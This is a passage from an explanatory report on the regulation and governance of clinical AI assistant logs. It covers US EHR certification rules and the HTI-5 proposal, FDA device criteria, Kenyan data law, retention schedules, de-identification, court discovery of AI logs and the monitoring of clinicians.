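A second set of federal rules applies to the companies that make EHRs. Certification of EHR software is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so most have it. In January 2024, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, used a rule known as HTI-1 to revise the certification criteria for decision support (ONC, 2024). Compliance began on 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

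HTI-1 distinguishes two kinds of decision support. Evidence-based tools apply rules that people have written, such as a warning about a drug allergy. Predictive tools learn relationships from training data and use them to make predictions or recommendations. An LLM assistant fits the second description.

Certified software must give users access to the "source attributes" of predictive tools, such as how the developer built and tested them. Developers must also manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply as part of their products. This risk-management duty does not cover an assistant that a hospital builds itself, as Duke did.

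The rule also requires certified software to let users give feedback on evidence-based tools, and to make that feedback available for export. If the amoxicillin advice had come from such a tool, the export might look like this:

| Required item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Amoxicillin dose advice |
| Action taken | Accepted |
| User's feedback, if any | None |
| User | Clinical officer A |
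| Date | 12 May 2026 |
| Location | Clinic 4 |

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a record of the clinician's response. But the duty covers only evidence-based tools, so the software need not collect the same data on an LLM's advice. The required items also leave out the patient, the input data and the text of the advice, so they are more useful for counting responses than for investigating any one of them.

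### The proposal to cut the rule

On 29 December 2025, the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, would have three main effects on records of AI advice:

| Current requirement | Under HTI-5 |
|---|---|
| Source attributes and risk management for predictive tools | Removed |
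| Audit logs, protection against tampering, and audit reports | Removed, though the office also asks for views on keeping them |
| Feedback data on evidence-based tools | Kept, under a new paragraph number |

The proposal keeps the feedback requirement but moves it from paragraph (b)(11)(ii)(C) to (b)(11)(ii)(B), replacing the current (B), which concerns data from patient referrals. The deletion of the current (B) could therefore be mistaken for the removal of the feedback requirement.

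ASTP/ONC gives several reasons for dropping the source attributes. Developers told the office that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. The office once estimated that better-informed choices of AI tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, but it now believes that the benefits are not materialising. It also found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or changed a source attribute since the start of 2025.

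That last point is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals have little reason to publish how often staff open such information. A committee could also find it useful when deciding whether to buy a tool, even if no clinician ever saw it. The developers' complaint about unequal treatment is more persuasive, because the requirements apply to certified EHR companies but not to many other technology firms that sell similar AI tools. ASTP/ONC acknowledges that it lacks authority over some of these firms.

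ASTP/ONC argues that the audit criteria have pushed developers to build their own logs into the EHR, when many hospitals would prefer one product that logs activity across all their systems. Certification never guaranteed compliance with HIPAA, which would still apply without the audit criteria. The argument has some force for LLM assistants, since an EHR's certified log would often miss the assistant's advice anyway. But the EHR's log also provides an independent check on the assistant's own trace. ASTP/ONC expects developers to keep the features they have already built, though the certification programme would no longer require this.

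In the alternative version, the office would keep the criteria on auditable events, audit reports and the auditing of actions on health information, because they can help identify fraud and support investigations. Both versions would clarify that federal rules against blocking access to health data cover automated access, including by autonomous AI systems. Without the alternative, the certified audit requirements would end just as more software might be reading charts.

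Comments on the proposed HTI-5 rule closed on 27 February 2026. ASTP/ONC's list of its rules, *Health data, technology, and interoperability Rules*, still showed HTI-5 as a proposal in March, and no final rule appears to have followed by December. The HTI-1 requirements remain in the regulations until a final rule takes effect.

### When the FDA treats an assistant as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

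1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from instruments or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's data or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance is more lenient on the third condition than the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options was likely to count as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that recommends "two tablets twice a day" could fall under this policy.

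The fourth condition would be harder to meet in the pneumonia case, because the clinical officer could not properly review the basis for the dose without seeing the date the weight was measured. A missing date could therefore affect an assistant's legal status as well as its safety. An LLM's written reasoning may also be too unreliable to meet this condition.

If the assistant is classified as a device, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but doctors' offices are exempt. None of these duties applies if the assistant is not a device.

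In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on ways to measure and monitor the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift and respond to it. The request creates no duties, so a hospital cannot treat it as a monitoring standard.

### Guidance without legal force

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after deployment and report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation. The guidance also covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and staff training. It is voluntary, but it could matter in a dispute because a lawyer might ask why a hospital had ignored its accreditor's advice.

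WHO's guidance of January 2024 covers large multimodal models, which can accept more than one type of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after release for models used on a large scale, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age or disability. Separate results for children would be useful for an assistant that calculates doses. The recommendation is not binding unless a government makes it law.

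### Kenya

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive. Organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a lawful purpose, and must normally report a serious data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Prompts and answers contain patients' details, so the Act covers an assistant's log as well as the patient's chart. The Act also gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An assistant that advises a clinical officer would usually fall outside that rule, provided the officer really makes the decision.

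The Digital Health Act of 2023 created an agency to run a national health information system and provides for regulating digital health services. Neither Act was written for LLM assistants or specifies what the record of a recommendation must contain. A clinic network such as Penda therefore has clear duties to protect its logs but must decide for itself what to put in them.

### Duties that cover the clinician's response

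Only HTI-1 expressly requires data on what a clinician did with advice, and it does so only for evidence-based tools. The AI Act does not mention such data, but a regulator could reasonably expect the log to include overrides, because a provider can hardly find out without them whether clinicians are able to override its system in practice. HIPAA may lead a hospital to record that a clinician entered an order, but not that the order followed a recommendation.

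| Jurisdiction | Duty or recommendation | Who bears it | Binding? | Date | Covers clinician responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Automatic event logs (Article 12) | Provider | Yes, for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Not expressly |
| EU | Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Yes, for high-risk systems | Same dates | Only if the log contains them |
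| EU | Oversight, monitoring and incident reports (Article 26) | Deployer | Yes, for high-risk systems | Same dates | Not expressly |
| EU | Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Yes, for high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice, same dates | Not expressly |
| US | HIPAA audit controls | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Yes | In force | No |
| US | HTI-1 feedback data | Developers of certified EHR software | Yes, for certification | 31 December 2024 | Yes, for evidence-based tools only |
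| US | HTI-5 cuts to AI and audit criteria | Developers of certified EHR software | No, a proposal | 29 December 2025 | Would keep the HTI-1 feedback data |
| US | FDA reports of harm | Manufacturers and hospitals | Yes, if the assistant is a device | In force | No |
| US | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals | No | September 2025 | Not expressly |
| International | WHO guidance on audits after release | Governments | No | January 2024 | Not expressly |
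| Kenya | Data Protection Act | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes | 2019 | No |

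## How long should records be kept, and who may read them?

The law sets minimums but leaves most of this decision to the deployer. Investigators and researchers want full records kept for many years, because errors can come to light late. In many countries, the time limit for a child's injury claim does not start until the child reaches adulthood, so a dispute about the four-year-old in the pneumonia case could begin in the 2040s. Privacy, security and cost are reasons to keep less, since a thief could steal any stored record or a curious employee could read it.

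### Why a prompt log is a medical file

A prompt log copies parts of many patients' charts. The assistant in Brussels can add up to 20 documents to one question, so a question about a cough may also put a psychiatric report or an HIV test result into the log. A child's notes often include details about the mother. The EHR may restrict who can open such notes, but the same restriction does not apply to the log unless a developer adds it.

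The log is also a record of staff behavior, because it shows what each clinician asked and which advice they dismissed. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting it as strictly as the EHR, with encryption, role-based access, and a record of everyone who reads it. They also warn that outsiders could use detailed logs to copy a provider's model or reconstruct its hidden instructions, which gives providers their own reason to want less detail in the log.

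One precaution is to replace each patient's name with a code and store the key elsewhere. The clinic can still use the key to trace patients, as it had to do to find other children with old weights. Because patients can still be traced, privacy law generally treats a coded log as personal data.

### What de-identification can and cannot do

De-identification goes further by removing the details that could reveal who a patient is. It suits copies for researchers or outside reviewers. For example, Korom and colleagues report that the physicians who rated visits in Penda's 2025 study read notes without patient identification. The clinic's own log needs to keep identifying details so that staff know which family to call after an error.

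Software can easily find identifying details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but free text is harder. The software may miss a misspelled name or a nickname, and it may delete "Parkinson" from a diagnosis because the word looks like a surname. A sentence without any names, such as "headteacher's only son, burned in the market fire", can still identify someone.

Small miss rates add up. If a prompt contains m identifying details and the software finds each with probability r, independently of the others, it cleans the whole prompt with probability

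P = r^m

If r is 99% and each prompt contains ten identifying details, P is about 90%, so about 765 of 8,000 daily prompts would still contain at least one such detail. These figures are invented. A clinic should measure r on its own notes, because names, languages and abbreviations differ between places.

Removing too much detail can destroy evidence. The simpler of HIPAA's two de-identification methods, a fixed list of details to remove, allows only the year of a date to remain. In the pneumonia case, a reader would then see a weight from 2025 and a visit in 2026, so the weight could have been one day old or almost two years old. If the software calculates the 14-month gap before it removes the dates, the copy can still show how old the weight was.

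Courts can also order the disclosure of de-identified logs. The law firm Anderson Kill describes a copyright case in which news publishers obtained an order for ChatGPT logs despite OpenAI's privacy objections. OpenAI removed personal details from the logs, but the firm notes that it is unclear how thoroughly. A strict confidentiality order covers the material.

### When the model company keeps nothing

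Many assistants send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, and that company may keep a copy. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company normally keeps its logs for detecting misuse, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps this content out of the logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an equivalent setting, under which the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer.

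In the pneumonia case, the child came back 20 days after the first visit. With a 30-day retention period, the model company's copy might have lasted until 11 June, but the company keeps such logs for its own checks, and the clinic could not count on getting the copy. With zero retention, the copy would have been gone before the child left the clinic. This would have protected the family's privacy but removed the best evidence of what the model received, unless the clinic or the assistant's provider had kept a copy. Before switching on zero retention, a deployer should check that its own log contains the full prompt and the displayed answer.

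Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for some models, including Claude Fable 5.1, unless it agrees otherwise, and may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Its code-execution tool can hold data for up to 30 days even for a customer with zero retention, so an assistant that used the tool to calculate doses could leave a copy of the data there. OpenAI notes that data sent to outside tools falls under the policies of the companies that run them. A deployer therefore has to check the retention rules for every feature its assistant uses.

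American hospitals can comply with HIPAA without zero retention. Anthropic directs organisations that handle patient data to a separate arrangement that allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

### Tiered retention and its cost

Noori and colleagues suggest tiered retention, which keeps summaries for longer than detailed traces. Since a risk rule could miss a case like the pneumonia one on the day, a clinic can keep every full trace for a year and choose afterwards which ones to keep longer. Its schedule might look like this (the periods are invented):

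| Record | Which runs | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Brief record | All | 20 years |
| Full trace | All | 1 year |
| Full trace | Pilots, the month after each update, risky cases and a 1% random sample | 5 years |
| Full trace | Runs involved in a complaint, incident or legal claim | Until the case is closed |

The brief record would contain the identifiers, the model version, the data that determined any dose, the displayed answer and the clinician's response.

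Storage is easy to estimate by multiplying the calls per day by the size of each record and by 365. Penda's assistant made about 8,000 calls a day. Assume 20 kB for a brief record, which is room for about 20,000 characters of plain English text, and 200 kB for a full trace:

| Size per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kB | 160 MB | 58 GB |
| 200 kB | 1.6 GB | 584 GB |

If 5% of calls qualify for the five-year tier, the schedule would need about 1.9 TB after 20 years, not counting backups, compared with 11.7 TB for keeping every full trace. Either amount fits on a few ordinary disks, so the price of storage is a poor reason for a clinic network to delete evidence. Privacy is a better reason, because a thief who copied the log would get about 3.5 million full prompts under the tiered schedule and 58 million without it.

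Costs can be much higher for systems that run constantly. The model in Bern produced 223,840 records for 212 patients. Noori and colleagues suggest compressing records and storing repeated material only once.

Planned deletion can also break a hash chain, because an auditor needs each record to recalculate its hash. The software can avoid this by adding the record's own hash to the chain instead of the record:

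hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(recordₙ))

The clinic can then delete the text, keep its hash and still check the rest of the chain. It should log the date of each deletion and the rule behind it, so that an outsider can tell routine deletion from a cover-up.

### What a sample loses when harm is rare

A 1% random sample of 8,000 calls a day gives 29,200 traces a year. That is enough to estimate a common figure, such as a red-alert rate of 20%, to within about half a percentage point. It is far less useful for rare harm. If a faulty update leads to k harmful recommendations before anyone corrects it, a sample that keeps a share s of all runs contains at least one of them with probability

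1 − (1 − s)^k

| Harmful recommendations | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Even a sample that catches one case cannot identify the other patients, which is why the clinic needs a brief record of every call.

The software should sample whole runs, not single calls. If it kept each call independently with a probability of 1%, it would keep all four calls of a four-call run only once in 100 million such runs.

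Adding risky cases to the sample helps with dangers that the clinic already knows about. But Noori and colleagues warn that runs that look low-risk could reveal slow failures or growing automation bias. They also point out that an organisation could reduce its recorded incidents by narrowing the rules for what it logs. Anyone whose performance is judged by the incident count should not set those rules.

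### Clinics with poor connections

An assistant that calls a remote model needs a connection to answer, so it can usually send a brief record at the same time. Storing records on the device matters more when the model runs locally, or when the connection drops before the clinician responds. Local models do not always need expensive equipment. The model in the Vietnamese tetanus pilot, which was not an LLM, ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

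The brief record in the schedule above is a sensible minimum. For clinics with neither an EHR nor patient numbers, Noori and colleagues suggest linking each record to a visit by its time, location and department. The records of two children who see the same clinical officer within a few minutes could still get mixed up, so the clinic should add the line number from its paper register.

Suppose a clinic sees 60 patients a day and the assistant makes five calls for each:

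| Record | Stored per day | Stored in 30 days offline | Time to upload one day at 50 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, 20 kB | 6 MB | 180 MB | 16 minutes |
| Full, 200 kB | 60 MB | 1.8 GB | 2 hours 40 minutes |

A cheap tablet can hold a month of either brief records or full traces, but a slow connection may only be able to send the brief records. The tablet should send those first and keep the full traces until it reaches a better network. It should delete its own copy only after the server has confirmed receipt. The clinic should encrypt the tablet, because a thief could otherwise read the details of up to 1,800 visits.

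Noori and colleagues write that MedLog can connect to OpenMRS and DHIS2, two open-source systems common in poorer countries, although none of their pilots tested this. OpenMRS is an EHR, so the assistant's record could point to the patient's visit there. Health ministries use DHIS2 largely for statistics, which makes it better suited to monthly totals, such as the number of doses the assistant calculated from outdated patient weights. A district office could use these totals to notice a problem without receiving any prompts.

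### Who may read what

A reasonable starting point is to give each reader only what their task requires:

| Reader | What they need | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or parent | The advice, the data behind it and the clinician's decision | Details about other people removed |
| Treating clinician | Advice about their own patients, and their own responses | No access to colleagues' figures |
| Quality team | Full traces of sampled and reported cases | A reason for each case they open |
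| Employer | Totals and trends for each clinic | No individual scores |
| Provider | Traces of faults, without names where possible | No other use without agreement |
| Researcher | De-identified or coded records | Ethical approval and a secure workplace |
| Regulator | Incident records and monitoring results | What the law allows it to request |
| Court | Records relevant to the case | A court order or legal request |

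A vendor's access to records can lead to a dispute. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* describes a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare in California over a tool that records consultations and drafts notes. The plaintiffs claim that Sharp did not get everyone's consent and that the vendor's staff could access patients' information in its cloud. These are only allegations, but a deployer should know which of the vendor's employees can open its logs, and should record each time they do.

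Researchers can often work without removing identifiable data from the hospital. The Bern pilot team exported coded and encrypted records to a secure research environment at ETH Zurich, and left out patients who had refused general consent to research. Noori and colleagues also suggest sending the analysis to each hospital and sharing only the totals.

### Can a patient demand the log?

Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* points out that AI tools now produce prompts, transcripts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations, and that health systems must decide which of these belong in the legal medical record. The legal medical record is the set of documents an organisation treats as its official account of a patient's care.

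Noori and colleagues suggest storing advice that influenced care in the EHR and keeping only pointers to it in the log. They argue that this would keep the log out of the legal medical record and the records that American patients can request under HIPAA. They also propose that patients' health data downloads could one day include their AI interactions. The two ideas are compatible if the EHR contains the displayed advice and the clinician's response, while the full trace stays in the log.

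Patients may still have a right to see text that has been moved to another database. HIPAA's right of access covers records that an organisation uses to make decisions about a patient, whichever database holds them. The EU's data protection law and Kenya's Data Protection Act also give people a right to see their personal data, with exceptions.

A patient of The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State asked for the recording of a video visit, which the clinic's software had used to draft a note for the doctor to edit. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a trial judge refused the request on 7 August 2026 in *Raphael v. Mantei*. The judge held that the recording was exempt from the state's law on access to health information because it served an "administrative purpose". Henry writes for the AMA, which had submitted arguments supporting the clinic.

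The decision would be a weak basis for refusing to release the assistant's log in the pneumonia case. It comes from one trial court and interprets one state's law. The exemption covers information that is "solely" for purposes such as administration or quality assurance, but the clinical officer used the assistant's advice to choose a treatment. The AMA and its partners argued that a recording is temporary material for writing a note, but that argument does not fit advice a clinician reads before deciding.

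### Can a court demand it?

A patient who cannot get a record on request may still obtain it in a lawsuit through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. American courts have for years ordered hospitals to produce EHR audit trails. In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a malpractice case, the Supreme Court in Monroe County, a New York trial court, granted a request for an audit trail.

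In *Vargas v. Lee*, Jose Vargas, who lost part of a leg after foot surgery in 2012, sought the hospital's audit trail to establish who had opened his records and when. According to the Journal of AHIMA, the trial court refused because it considered the audit trail to be metadata, which parties do not routinely have to produce. Leddy (2019) reports that an appeal court then compelled the hospital to hand it over, nearly five years after Vargas had first asked for it.

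Plaintiffs do not get an audit trail automatically. In a 2025 decision, the New York courts required the plaintiffs to show "beyond mere conjecture" that it would yield relevant information, and found that they had. In another order, the courts let the plaintiffs first question an employee who understood the hospital's records system, and left the audit trail for later if the answers did not explain the gaps in the records.

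These cases concern access logs. No published malpractice decision appears to have ordered a hospital to produce an LLM clinical assistant's prompts. In Marshall Dennehey's slides, *Anticipated AI Discovery Issues* (2026), defence lawyers call such requests novel and expect them to resemble those in lawsuits over defective products.

The legal trend is clearer outside medicine. National Law Review's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) concludes from recent decisions that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are open to discovery. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) also says that the ordinary rules on preserving and producing electronic records apply. A hospital should expect a court to treat its assistant's log the same way.

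Missing records can also create legal problems. Alston & Bird describes a 2026 case in which an expert witness's assistant had not kept a complete log of AI prompts, and the other side argued for sanctions. The court ordered the plaintiff to disclose any further prompts or confirm after a careful search that there were none. By July, the order was on hold while another judge considered an objection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata*.

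A deletion schedule therefore needs a legal hold, which stops deletion once a party expects a lawsuit. Marshall Dennehey warns that a defendant who loses evidence may face an adverse inference, in which the court assumes the missing records would have hurt the defendant's case. It is not always obvious when a lawsuit becomes likely. In the pneumonia case, the safe date to start the hold was 1 June, when the clinic learned of the low dose, even though the family had not yet complained.

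### Monitoring health workers

The records that help a clinic investigate a wrong dose also let it monitor its staff. There is a good case for showing clinicians their own figures, because they see patients one at a time and may not notice a pattern. Penda's clinicians learned this when managers showed them how they ranked. Patients also have an interest in this monitoring, and a clinic that could have spotted repeated unsafe orders but chose not to look would struggle to explain that to a patient's family.

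In a survey at Penda, every respondent with access to AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Korom and colleagues found no sign in these answers that individual feedback had turned staff against the tool. But staff were commenting on the tool, not the ranking, and some may have hesitated to criticise their employer's project.

The main objection to letting managers read the records is that people behave differently when a manager may be reading. A junior clinician who asks the assistant how to treat a common illness is doing the right thing, but the question also reveals a gap in their knowledge. If they fear that someone will hold the question against them, they may use a public chatbot instead, which the clinic cannot log.

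Individual figures can also be unfair by chance. Suppose 50 equally good clinicians each see 100 patients a month, and each visit has a 20% chance of ending with an unresolved alert. The lowest monthly rate among the 50 would typically be about 11% and the highest about 29%. A ranking would make this look like a large difference in skill. Clinicians who treat the sickest patients would also look worse for reasons they cannot control.

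The most important safeguard is to separate quality review from discipline. The quality team can read named records and discuss them privately with the clinician, while managers receive only totals for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified. Managers should not be able to search the log when they decide on pay, promotion or attendance.

The separation needs exceptions to protect patients from a clinician who falsifies records or continues a dangerous practice after support and warnings. The clinic should write down these exceptions in advance. If one applies, a separate investigator should gather the evidence, and the clinician should be able to see all of it, including what the screen displayed. In the pneumonia case, this would stop a manager from judging the clinical officer only by the click on "Accept".

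Noori and colleagues recommend presenting the log as a tool for learning and giving clinicians strong representation on the body that governs it. That is sensible, but calling the log a learning tool will not reassure staff for long if managers can still open individual records. Staff should know before the launch what the log contains, who reads it and when the clinic deletes it. The clinic should not promise complete confidentiality, because a court may demand the records. In the United States, many states protect a hospital review committee's discussions from disclosure, but usually not the ordinary records the committee has read.

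In a small clinic, the owner may be the manager, the reviewer and a colleague, so these roles can't be separated on site. Two clinics can review each other's cases instead. They can also delete records of how long each clinician spent on each screen after a few months, since these are among the most intrusive data in the log and are weak evidence of whether the clinician exercised judgement.
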